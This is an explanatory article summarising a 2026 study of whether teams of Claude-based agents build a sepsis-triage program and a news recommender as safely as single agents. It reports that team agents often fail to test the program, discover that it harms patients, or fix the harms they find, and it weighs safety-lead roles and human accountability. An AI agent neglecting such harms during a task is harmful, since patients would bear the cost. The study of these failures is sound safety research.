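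Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent alone. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents could not fully meet both goals.

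Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, teams using the same model did only 3 points worse than single agents. So an organisation cannot assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

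Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix harms they had discovered. They tended to keep to their own part of the work. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

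Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, helped more, raising the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. The specification alone did not lead agents to test more, and probably worked by making them more cautious. The researchers used only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

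The experiment did not test people, so it doesn't show that a human organisation should name one responsible person, though people may well have the same weakness. It also used "responsibility" in a narrow sense, as the researchers measured whether agents looked for problems and fixed them. An AI safety lead that misses a fatal error doesn't owe anyone an explanation and has nothing to lose. A hospital could use one to get better software, but it would still need a person to answer to patients' families. Staff might even find it easier to avoid blame if they could say that the safety lead had approved the program.

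A safety lead also could not make the sepsis task's two goals compatible. If a hospital director gave a team of agents the same instructions, the agents would have to choose between missing cases and exceeding the budget. The director would be answerable for leaving that choice to them, however well they had divided the work.
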